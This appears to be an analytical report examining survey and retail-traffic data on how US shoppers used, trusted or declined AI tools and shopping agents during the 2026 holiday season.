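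If the shopper approved the exact item the agent bought, they would probably have to rely on the shop's return policy. They would have a stronger complaint if the agent exceeded a spending limit or bought something they had ruled out. A record of their instructions, such as the one in Google's payment protocol, could help prove this. The hardest case is when the agent followed every instruction but still chose badly, because nobody clearly broke a rule.

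*Holiday shoppers expect AI to save them over $190 this year* (Walk-Morris, 2026) covers a survey by Forethought, which sells AI assistants to businesses, in which 82% of shoppers expected brands to make good on promises that their AI had broken. That expectation would apply to a discount that a shop's own chatbot offered by mistake. It is less clear what a shop owes someone whose outside agent misread its product page.

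### Help with gifts and trust with payments

Money Talks News' *Is AI This Holiday Shopping Season's Secret Santa?* (2026) reported that 65% of shoppers were open to AI's help with gift ideas, while 23% trusted it with payment. The two figures come from different surveys, and the 65% figure is not about gift ideas.

The 65% comes from a Morning Consult survey of more than 1,000 US adults for Visa, and includes anyone who would let AI assist with their holiday shopping in any way. Respondents were more willing to use AI for comparing prices (61%), checking availability (59%) and finding discounts (57%) than for gift ideas (54%). The Bank of America survey asked about plans rather than willingness, and 14% planned to use AI for gift ideas.

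The 23% originally comes from Visa's Trust Index, which the Harris Poll conducted with 2,065 US consumers from May 26 to 28, 2026. Forestell (2026), in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*, describes it as the share who trust generative AI to handle payment transactions for them. The poll ran months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, so respondents were not judging that product.

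The 65% and 23% figures therefore come from different people at different times. A large gap probably still exists, because other Visa research, the 2026 Global Digital Shopping Index, found that fewer than 40% of consumers would let an agent handle their payment credentials, and that trust falls steeply between finding a product and paying for it.

Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, stresses another result from the Trust Index. Trust rose from 23% to 61% when the question specified that Visa would secure the transaction. About 1,030 people answered the payment question for each brand, so the 38-point difference is too large to be due to chance. But Visa commissioned the survey and sells the service. The result also concerns payment security, which doesn't prevent AI from choosing the wrong present, so Visa's name would do little to reassure the 26% in the bank's survey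 whose complaint was about recommendations.

### Does trust grow with use?

Payment companies expect consumers' trust in AI purchasing to grow. Forestell argues that consumers need to see agents work reliably under human supervision before they will accept fully autonomous purchases. Michael Brown, an economist at Visa, told *USA Today* that people were also hesitant about online banking, which is now part of everyday life. Bansal and colleagues also support keeping people in control of important purchases and giving agents more freedom as they prove trustworthy.

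The industry's predictions about timing have been poor. In December 2025, after agents had made hundreds of test purchases, Visa (2025) announced that 2025 would be the last year in which consumers shopped and checked out alone. It expected agents to complete millions of purchases by the 2026 holiday season. In September 2026, Forestell wrote that fully autonomous purchasing was still in its "early days." PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* reports that Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said consumers weren't yet giving agents control of payments. These remarks show that the change is taking longer than Visa predicted, but not that the theory about trust is wrong.

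Some evidence suggests that consumers are becoming more familiar with AI. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that 47% of US consumers used AI for at least one shopping task in October 2025, according to Visa and Morning Consult. Wahba gives a figure of 54% for 2026. In Visa's holiday survey, 24% of respondents said they were more comfortable with AI than the year before. The published results don't include the share who had become less comfortable, so it is unknown whether comfort rose overall.

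People who use AI to find products don't necessarily trust it with money. In the Trust Index, 72% of consumers had used an AI assistant, but 23% trusted AI to handle payments. If both figures describe the same population, at least 49% of consumers had used an assistant but did not trust AI to handle payments.

None of these surveys followed the same people over time. If users of shopping agents turned out to trust them more, it might be because trusting people were the first to try them. A better test would give some shoppers an agent for several months, and ask both them and similar shoppers without one about trust before and after.

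Using AI can also reduce shoppers' trust in it. In Forethought's survey, 41% of shoppers said they had abandoned an online cart because of an AI chatbot, and many were frustrated that chatbots couldn't understand their questions. If agents keep failing as often as they did in Visa's test, more use could easily lead more people to distrust them.

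## Personal and ethical objections to AI

In the Bank of America survey, 42% of those who declined AI gave "personal or ethical" as their reason, making it the most common one. That answer doesn't specify the objection, so respondents might have been thinking of lost jobs, a data center's water use or their own dislike of chatbots.

### How many of the 42% could be ethical?

Based on the survey's results, anywhere from none to all of the shoppers who chose "personal or ethical" reasons could have had ethical objections. "Personal" is broad enough to include a lack of interest, which is common among people who avoid AI. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23, 51% said they never use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot." Of the five possible reasons Pew offered them, lack of interest was a major reason for 60%,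 privacy for 54%, doubts about accuracy for 45% and not knowing how to use one for 29%. Lack of interest isn't among the three reasons that Sataua reports from the bank's survey, so some uninterested shoppers may have chosen "personal or ethical" as the closest option.

Others may have meant that they want to keep gifts personal, although the survey had a separate answer for that. The shares for the three reasons add up to 105%, so if everyone who declined gave at least one of them, no more than 5% of those people gave both of these answers. Even so, someone who insists on choosing every present could have given either answer.

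Pew didn't offer ethical opposition as a reason, but Gallup did in a February 2026 study of 23,717 US employees. *AI in the Workplace* (Kemp, 2026) reports that in organizations that provide AI tools, 43% of employees who never used AI and 25% of those who used it infrequently said they were ethically opposed to using it. Gallup separately counted a preference for existing ways of working, at 46% of non-users, so its figure isolates ethical opposition much better than the bank's does.

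Figures from Pew and Gallup allow a rough estimate of ethical opposition among the bank's respondents, assuming that everyone who planned to use AI for the holidays already used chatbots. By Pew's figures, the 72% who declined would then consist of 51% of adults who never use chatbots and 21% who do. If Gallup's 43% applied to the non-users and its 25% to the users, about 27% of all adults would be ethically opposed, or 38% of those who declined.

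This estimate would account for nearly all of the 42%, but it is probably too high. Gallup's non-users had turned down a tool their employer provided, whereas many of Pew's non-users had no interest in chatbots or didn't know how to use them. The estimate still makes it plausible that ethical objections explain a substantial part of the answer.

### Which objections are common?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results from two surveys of about 1,300 adults on a probability panel. The table shows the share of respondents who expected AI to have a somewhat or very negative impact on each area over the next 10 years. The figures for the creative arts are from February and March 2026, and the others are from June and July.

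| Area | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 72% | 72% | 68% | 64% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 69% | 57% | 60% | 50% |
| Environmental protection and sustainability | 48% | 67% | 53% | 41% | 35% |
| The creative arts | 43% | 53% | 50% | 38% | 32% |

The environment divides the generations most, with a gap of 32 points between the youngest and oldest adults. Privacy worries all ages about equally.

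**Jobs.** Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, found that 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years. That is a forecast rather than a moral objection, and people could hold it out of self-interest. However, Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that only 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. Many people therefore seem to expect that AI will mostly cost other people their jobs, which is closer to an ethical concern.

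Many also blame the companies. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of adults said AI companies and developers were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers, and the same share said they were encouraging its use to give themselves more power. Views were mixed, however, since 71% also said the companies and developers were encouraging its use for scientific and medical advancements.

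AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) found that 41% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact. Americans were less concerned about the impact of cryptocurrencies, meat production or air travel.

Polls in 2026 asked more about data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their local area, and 48% were strongly opposed. The Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* reports that at least half of the opponents in an April Gallup survey cited effects on resources such as water, energy and farmland, while roughly 20% cited higher bills and living costs. Texas Scorecard (2026) reports a different balance in Quinnipiac's March poll, where 72% cited electricity costs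 and 64% cited water use. The two pollsters may have collected the reasons differently. Fear of a higher electricity bill is a practical complaint, and a person who has it may have no moral objection to using a chatbot for shopping.

**Creators' work.** AI companies have trained their models on books, pictures and music, often without the creators' consent. Annenberg's question about the creative arts doesn't mention this, so the 43% doesn't measure how many people object to it. The published questions in YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 adult citizens from April 1 to 5, are about AI's role in filmmaking. Replacing all actors with AI characters was unacceptable to 71%, writing the script with AI to 50%, and generating visual effects to 22%. People evidently object more to AI taking over a creative role than to its use as a tool, but they could hold that view without having thought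 about consent.

**Privacy.** In Pew's February survey, 71% of respondents thought increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% thought it would make their information more secure. Shoppers with this worry could reasonably call it personal, ethical or neither, so it is especially hard to say how much of the bank's 42% privacy explains.

YouGov also asked people whether they had used AI for various tasks and, if not, whether they would consider it. Only 20% ruled out using it to look up the answer to a question, but 50% ruled out using it to get advice on a personal matter, 52% to write an email to someone and 69% to have a conversation for companionship. People seem more resistant to using AI the more a task involves their relationships.

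Product recommendations were near the lower end, with 33% ruling them out. Women were more likely than men to rule them out (40% vs. 26%), and people aged 65 and over were more likely to than those under 30 (39% vs. 24%). Women are also more pessimistic about AI in general. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43% of women and 36% of men in Pew's February survey expected AI to have a negative impact on society.

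If YouGov's estimate that 33% of people rule out AI product recommendations also holds for the bank's respondents, more than half of those who declined AI for the holidays had not ruled out its recommendations in general. Their refusal would then have more to do with gifts, or with not needing help, than with principle. The true share who rule out recommendations could be higher than 33%, because YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which may lean toward people who like technology.

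### Did concern rise between 2025 and 2026?

Pew found hardly any change in concern about AI. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The 2026 figure alone has a margin of error of ±1.8 points, so there may have been no rise.

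Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans who believed AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, close to the 40% recorded in 2023. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 10 years rose from 73% to 79%, and trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. Harici dates the newer Gallup survey to May 4 to 11, four months before the bank's.

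Both pollsters found larger changes among young adults. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 47% to 55%. In Gallup's survey, the share of that age group who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 36% to 47%. If growing concern explains the bank's result, planned AI use should have fallen most among its Gen Z respondents.

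Opposition to data centers grew even faster. Annenberg found that it rose from 49% to 61% between two surveys about four months apart. Most respondents took part in both, and opposition among them rose by a similar amount. The share who expected AI to be bad for the US did not rise (42% in the first survey and 39% in the second), so people can evidently turn against data centers without thinking worse of AI as a whole.

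A modest rise in refusal is therefore plausible, but a 23-point rise is not. Even if everyone in Gallup's 8-point increase had planned to use AI for holiday shopping in 2025 and decided against it in 2026, they would account for only about a third of the change.

### Could it be AI fatigue?

Lora Monfared of Bank of America suggested AI fatigue as a possible cause but didn't define it. The term could reasonably mean a loss of interest among people who have used AI or heard a lot about it. Someone who objects to AI on principle may find it fascinating and still refuse to use it.

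A pollster could separate tired users from committed objectors by asking people who declined whether they had used AI for shopping before and whether they would use a much better tool. A tired user might say yes to both, while a committed objector should say no to the second. The pollster could also ask about disappointment, a third reason for declining. Fortune (2026) mentions a lawyer named Bloch who tried AI for legal research and found that it made things up. A more accurate tool might win back a user like this.

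Annenberg's surveys offer the best evidence that some people stopped using AI. The share of adults who had not used or interacted with AI in the past month rose from 16% in the spring to 21% in the summer, and the share who did so almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. The margin of error on each change is about 4 points after accounting for the panel's weighting. A change in the sample probably doesn't explain the results, since 1,241 people answered both surveys.

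Near-daily AI use among adults under 30 fell from 25% to 14%, possibly because many students have no coursework in June and July. Among people aged 65 and over, the share who hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 25% to 34%. School holidays can't explain that rise, but this group had only about 290 members and the change is within its margin of error. Annenberg didn't publish people's reasons for stopping, so fatigue is only one possible explanation.

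Most other figures point to growing use. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who reported interacting with AI at least several times a day rose from 31% in June 2025 to 36% in February 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. In the bank's own payment records, 38% more households paid for AI in February 2026 than the 2024 average (Bank of America Institute, 2026). But Pew's and the bank's figures end in February, so they would miss any fatigue that set in over the summer. The Rutgers figure counts anyone who has ever used AI, so it can't fall when people stop using it.

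YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. The 40% who had used it but didn't use it regularly must include both people who gave up and people who are content to use it now and then. In another February survey, *Technology Use* (2026), YouGov asked respondents which of 40 technologies they had used in the past but no longer did. The list included fax machines and pagers but not AI chatbots. YouGov asked only how often people used chatbots.

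Some chatbot users are also lukewarm about chatbots and could grow tired of them. In Pew's February survey, 25% of chatbot users, or about 12% of all adults, said they enjoyed using chatbots "not too much" or "not at all," though some of them may never have enjoyed it.

### Do people with objections avoid AI?

Annenberg sorted respondents by how much they had used AI in the past month. Non-users had not used it, light users had used it once or a few times, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day. The table shows how common each view was in June and July 2026.

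| View | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative impact on the US | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will have a negative impact on jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| AI will have a negative impact on the environment | 54% | 47% | 46% |
| AI will have a negative impact on privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Opposes new data centers in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

People who think AI will be bad for the country overall use it less. They may avoid it because of that view, or people who use it may come to see more good in it. But the groups differed little on specific harms. Heavy users were as likely as non-users to expect harm to jobs and privacy, and the 8-point gap between them on the environment is within the margin of error.

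Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were the age group most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%) and also the most likely to use chatbots (66%). Among people aged 65 and over, 35% expected harm and 23% used chatbots.

Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,000 adults, in which 73.4% used AI at least once a month and 62.2% opposed building more data centers in the US. At least 35.6% of respondents therefore did both (73.4 + 62.2 − 100).

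One reason may be that people think AI's harms fall mostly outside their own routines. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April poll for Fox News in which the share of voters who thought AI hurts privacy was 50 points higher than the share who thought it helps. The difference was only 5 points for people's daily lives.

Being ethically opposed to using AI is a stronger position than worrying about its effects, and it is more closely tied to avoiding AI. In Gallup's workplace study, 43% of non-users and 25% of infrequent users were ethically opposed to using it. Those infrequent users had used AI despite their objection, perhaps because they were under pressure from a manager or a deadline.

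Gift shopping involves no such pressure. Someone who uses AI at work can easily refuse it when buying presents, so ethical objections may affect holiday plans more than AI use in general. Many of the bank's respondents probably used AI for other things and could make that choice. If 51% of adults never used chatbots, as Pew found in February, and 72% did not plan to use AI for the holidays, at least 21% used chatbots but did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping.

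## What shoppers did with AI in the 2026 season

On Cyber Monday, November 30, 2026, AI tools sent nearly twice as many visits to US retail sites as on the same day in 2025. This is consistent with the Bank of America survey, in which 72% of adults did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping, because the other 28%, about 75 million people, could easily produce that much traffic. Companies that track online shopping also count visits and orders rather than people, so their figures are a poor check on a survey of adults.

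### Visits from AI tools

AI referral traffic, meaning visits to a shop's website through a link in an AI assistant, grew 91% on Cyber Monday, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). This is less than the 130% rise Adobe forecast for the season in September, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Adobe puts US online holiday spend at $275.1 billion, up 6.7%*. The 91% covers only one day, so the figure for the full season could still be closer to the forecast.

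Growth in Cyber Monday traffic from AI slowed sharply, from about 670% between 2024 and 2025 to 91% between 2025 and 2026. Adobe reports that this traffic rose by 1,373% over the two years, to 14.7 times its 2024 level. Dividing 14.7 by the 1.91-fold rise in the second year gives a 7.7-fold rise in the first, which is growth of about 670%.

Salesforce, which sells AI agents and other software to shops, also tracks this traffic. It estimated US growth at 67%, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026), published on Cyber Monday.

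Growth rates like these can come from a very small base. Adobe reported the growth in AI visits but not their share of all visits. As a hypothetical example, if AI links brought in 1% of visits in 2025 and total visits stayed the same, growth of 130% would raise their share to 2.3%, and growth of 91% would raise it to 1.9%.

Counting clicks also misses a lot of AI use. A shopper might get an idea from ChatGPT and then type in the shop's address, or buy the present in a physical store. Huamani (2026) points out in *US shoppers spent billions on Black Friday while seeking wide-ranging deals* that physical stores still account for most Black Friday sales. Clicks on outside links also leave out questions to an assistant built into a shop's own site. On the other hand, one person who follows a chatbot's links to five shops makes five visits.

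### Why AI visitors buy more often

The conversion rate is the share of visits that end in a purchase. Adobe found that on Cyber Monday it was 72% higher for visits from AI tools than for visits from other channels, such as social media, email and paid search. The table compares AI visits with other visits in both years.

| Measure | Cyber Monday 2025 | Cyber Monday 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion rate | 17% higher | 72% higher |
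| Revenue per visit | 35% higher | 103% higher |
| Time spent on the site | 36% more | 94% more |
| Pages viewed per visit | 2% more | 47% more |
| Chance of leaving immediately | 29% lower | 51% lower |

Visits through AI links grew by 91%, less than Adobe had forecast, but purchases through those links probably grew much faster. If the conversion rate of other visits stayed the same, the rate for AI visits rose by 47% (1.72 ÷ 1.17), which means purchases rose by about 181%.

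Larger orders explain only a small part of the difference in revenue. Revenue per visit is the conversion rate multiplied by the average order value, so orders from AI visits were about 18% larger than others in 2026 (2.03 ÷ 1.72), up from about 15% in 2025.

The conversion rate is probably high because people click the link late in their search. Someone who has spent ten minutes comparing headphones in a chatbot may visit a shop's website only after choosing a pair, while someone who taps on an advertisement may not intend to buy headphones at all. The chatbot user has done some of their browsing before reaching the shop's website, and might have bought the headphones anyway.

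Discounts could also narrow the difference by making other visitors more likely to buy. That would fit the figure for September, when AI visitors converted 90% better than others (Sugue, 2026, *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites*).

The result also depends heavily on the comparison group. MarTech's *How AI agents shaped the record-breaking 2025 holiday season* reports Salesforce data in which visits from AI search converted nine times as often as visits from social media, where many people who click through are only browsing. Adobe's much smaller lead of 17% on Cyber Monday that year compares AI visits with all other visits.

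### What Salesforce credits to AI

Salesforce's figures are much larger than Adobe's traffic data would suggest. Salesforce (2025) credited AI and agents with $3 billion of US online sales on Black Friday 2025, about a sixth of the $18 billion it had forecast for the day. It credited them with $67 billion worldwide during Cyber Week, the seven days ending on Cyber Monday.

These figures appear to include shops' own recommendation systems. Salesforce says AI and agents influenced 20% of orders "via personalized product recommendations and conversational customer service." Suggested products on a shop's page would fit that description, even if the shopper has never used a chatbot. So someone who told the bank they wouldn't use AI could add to the total without noticing.

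The trend is in the same direction. The 2024 total in the table is calculated backward from the 7% growth that Salesforce reported for 2025. The 2026 figures are Salesforce's forecast, reported in TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026).

| Cyber Week | Online sales worldwide | Sales credited to AI and agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $315 billion | $60 billion | 19% |
| 2025 | $336.6 billion | $67 billion | 20% |
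| 2026 (forecast) | $357 billion | $75.8 billion | 21% |

Salesforce's AI share of sales has hardly changed, while Adobe's count of AI visits on Cyber Monday rose almost fifteenfold between 2024 and 2026. Adobe covers only the United States, but that can't plausibly explain the difference. If chatbots were behind most of the sales Salesforce credits to AI, the share should have risen steeply. Most of those sales probably came from recommendation systems that shops were already using in 2024.

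The two companies' figures also differ greatly in size. Suppose again that AI links brought in 1.9% of visits on Cyber Monday 2026. With 2.03 times the revenue per visit of other traffic, they would account for about 3.8% of online sales. They would need to bring in about 11% of visits to reach 20% of sales.

"Influenced" is a loose standard too. A shopper who clicks on a recommended scarf might have bought it anyway, and a shop can find out only by hiding recommendations from some visitors and comparing sales. Salesforce sells the software, so it has a reason to prefer a broad definition. Even so, its count for Cyber Week 2025 was $6 billion below its forecast of $73 billion (22% of sales).

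Huamani reports that Adobe counted $13.1 billion in total US online sales on Black Friday 2026, while Salesforce counted $19.1 billion. The totals probably differ because the companies use different data, so it would be a mistake to apply one company's AI share to the other's total.

### Do AI users spend more?

Several companies reported that people who use AI buy more. The Agile Brand Guide's *From Finding Deals to Filling Carts* (2026) gives figures from Constructor, which supplies search and AI tools to online shops. Over the holiday weekend, shoppers who used a retailer's AI agent were three times as likely to make a purchase as those who didn't, and their orders were 13% larger.

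Salesforce's data show a similar pattern, according to TMTPost. People who ordered through a brand's shopping agent spent 8% more per order and bought 23% more items. They therefore paid about 12% less per item (1.08 ÷ 1.23), which gives no sign that the agents steered them toward more expensive products.

As with Walmart's assistant Sparky, these differences don't show that AI causes people to spend more, because its users may already have been planning to buy. An imaginary shop with 2,000 visitors shows how strong this effect can be. Of these, 400 arrive ready to buy and have a 40% chance of doing so, while the other 1,600 are browsing and have a 5% chance. The shop's AI assistant doesn't affect anyone's decision.

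| Group | Ready to buy | Browsing | Purchases | Share who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the assistant | 300 | 300 | 120 + 15 = 135 | 22.5% |
| Did not use it | 100 | 1,300 | 40 + 65 = 105 | 7.5% |

Users of the assistant are three times as likely to buy, as in Constructor's data, even though the assistant hasn't produced any extra sales. A shop could measure the real effect by offering the assistant to a random half of its visitors and comparing the share of each half that buys. The first half must include visitors who ignored the assistant.

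The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that brands with AI shopping agents grew their sales 69% faster than traditional retailers during Cyber Week. This doesn't show that the agents caused the faster growth, because brands that can afford one may also have better websites, larger advertising budgets or more popular products.

Such ratios are also unstable. Salesforce reported that retailers with agents grew 32% faster during Cyber Week 2025 and 59% faster over that whole season. In its 2026 forecast, it reported that brands with agents were growing seven times as fast. A ratio of two growth rates becomes very large when the lower rate is close to zero. If one group grows by 7% and the other by 1%, the first is growing seven times as fast, but the difference is only six percentage points.

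### Choosing with AI and buying with AI

*More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that AI agents placed about one Black Friday order in 6,150, or 0.016%. Meta's agent Muse placed 53% of the agent orders in data from Forter, which helps shops detect fraud. Few people had access to the newest tools and some shops block agents, so the 0.016% figure doesn't show how many people would have used an agent if they could.

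Agents visited shops far more often than they bought from them. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week*, reports that traffic from AI shopping agents on one company's platform was four times that of the month before, driven mainly by people's personal agents. Adobe instead counts people clicking on links. An agent can check dozens of shops for one pair of boots, so its owner may generate more traffic than many human shoppers. The increase over the previous month also includes the normal rush for Black Friday deals.

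Manic also reports that more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy. This and the bank's 28% can both be true, because the 28% is a share of all adults. YouGov had found that 46% of adults were likely to shop in the 2025 sales. If that share shopped on Black Friday, up to about 61% of them could have used AI without the share of all adults passing 28%.

The Agile Brand Guide's report on Cyber Week gives a lower figure, with one in five shoppers starting their shopping with AI. This figure probably comes from a survey, because a shop can't easily see where a person's search began. Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week* cites a Salesforce survey of 501 Australian consumers in which 20% also used AI as their first stop. These figures would not include people who turn to AI later, perhaps to check a price.

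### How AI traffic can grow while most adults decline

Traffic from AI tools can double with no new users if existing users click twice as many links. This could easily happen as chatbots get better at showing products, and a person who found a good deal in November may well ask a chatbot again in December.

The same arithmetic gives a rough check on whether AI use fell. If actual use fell as steeply as planned use did in the bank's surveys, from 51% to 28%, each user would have had to make about 3.5 times as many visits for the total to rise by 91%. If actual use more than doubled, as planned use did in YouGov's polls, the total could have risen that much without anyone making more visits.

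Adobe's data fit YouGov's trend better than they fit the bank's, which adds to the doubts about the bank's 2025 figure. But a 3.5-fold rise in visits per user isn't impossible. Many of the people who dropped out might have been casual users who rarely clicked, so losing them would barely have reduced total visits.

Much of the traffic may also be unrelated to gifts. On Cyber Monday, Adobe found that online sales of personal hygiene products were 320% above their average level in October. Sales of household cleaning items were up 129% and baby products 124%. Shoppers also spent $1.9 billion on furniture, which people rarely give as a gift.

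People who follow a chatbot's links to such products add to Adobe's count. But if they took the bank's question to be about presents, they could have truthfully said they didn't plan to use AI for holiday shopping.

### How well do plans predict behavior?

Research on other kinds of behavior suggests that people who say they won't do something are more likely to do as they say than people who say they will. In *Intention–Behavior Relations* (2002), the psychologist Paschal Sheeran reviewed studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening. A median of 47% of people who intended to do something didn't do it, while only 7% of those who didn't intend to do it did it anyway.

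If these rates held in the bank's survey, about 15% of adults would have planned to use AI and done so (0.28 × 0.53), and another 5% would have used it without planning to (0.72 × 0.07). Actual use would then be about 20%, even lower than the 28% who planned to use it.

There is good reason to doubt that estimate, because using AI takes less effort than exercising. People often fail to exercise when they plan to, and they rarely do it without planning to. Asking a chatbot for a gift idea takes a few seconds, and a person who is stuck on December 22 might try it on impulse. If a quarter of those who had declined AI did this, they would add 18% of adults to the total instead of 5%, and total use would be about 33%. The group that declined is so large that its changes of mind affect the total more than those of the people who planned to use AI.

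Changes in plans also tend to produce smaller changes in behavior. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that strengthened one group's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36. Applying Sheeran's earlier rates to the bank's 23-point fall in planned use gives a fall of about 11 points in actual use, from 30% to 20%. Even if the fall in plans was real, actual use probably fell by less.

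Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta (2007) found in *When do purchase intentions predict sales?* that people's plans to buy predict purchases better for existing products than for new ones, over short periods than over long ones, and for specific brands than for general categories. They studied buying products rather than using a tool to choose them. If the same patterns apply, answers to the bank's question were less likely to predict behavior on all three counts, because AI shopping tools are new, Ipsos asked about them in mid-September, and "AI tools" is a very broad category.

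### What would contradict the survey?

A conflicting survey of people's plans would be the most direct evidence against the bank's result. If another pollster had asked a random sample of US adults the same question in September and found that only 45% did not plan to use AI, at least one of the two results would be wrong.

The best test of the broader claim that most adults did their holiday shopping without AI would be for Ipsos to ask its September respondents in January whether they had used AI to compare prices, find gift ideas or write a card. The claim would be false if at least half of adults had. If everyone who planned to use AI did so, at least 31% of those who had not planned to would also have to use it for the total to reach half. If only 53% of the planners followed through, as in Sheeran's review, that share would rise to about 49%.

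Browsing records from volunteers who also answered the survey would not depend on memory, but they would leave out purchases in physical stores and people who refuse to share their records.

Another doubling of AI traffic, a higher conversion rate or a larger sales figure from Salesforce would not contradict the survey. Even if AI links brought in a third of all visits to shops, most of those visits could come from the 28% of adults who planned to use AI. The tiny number of orders placed by agents does not support the 72% figure, because a person who asks a chatbot for ten gift ideas and then pays for one themselves has still used AI.
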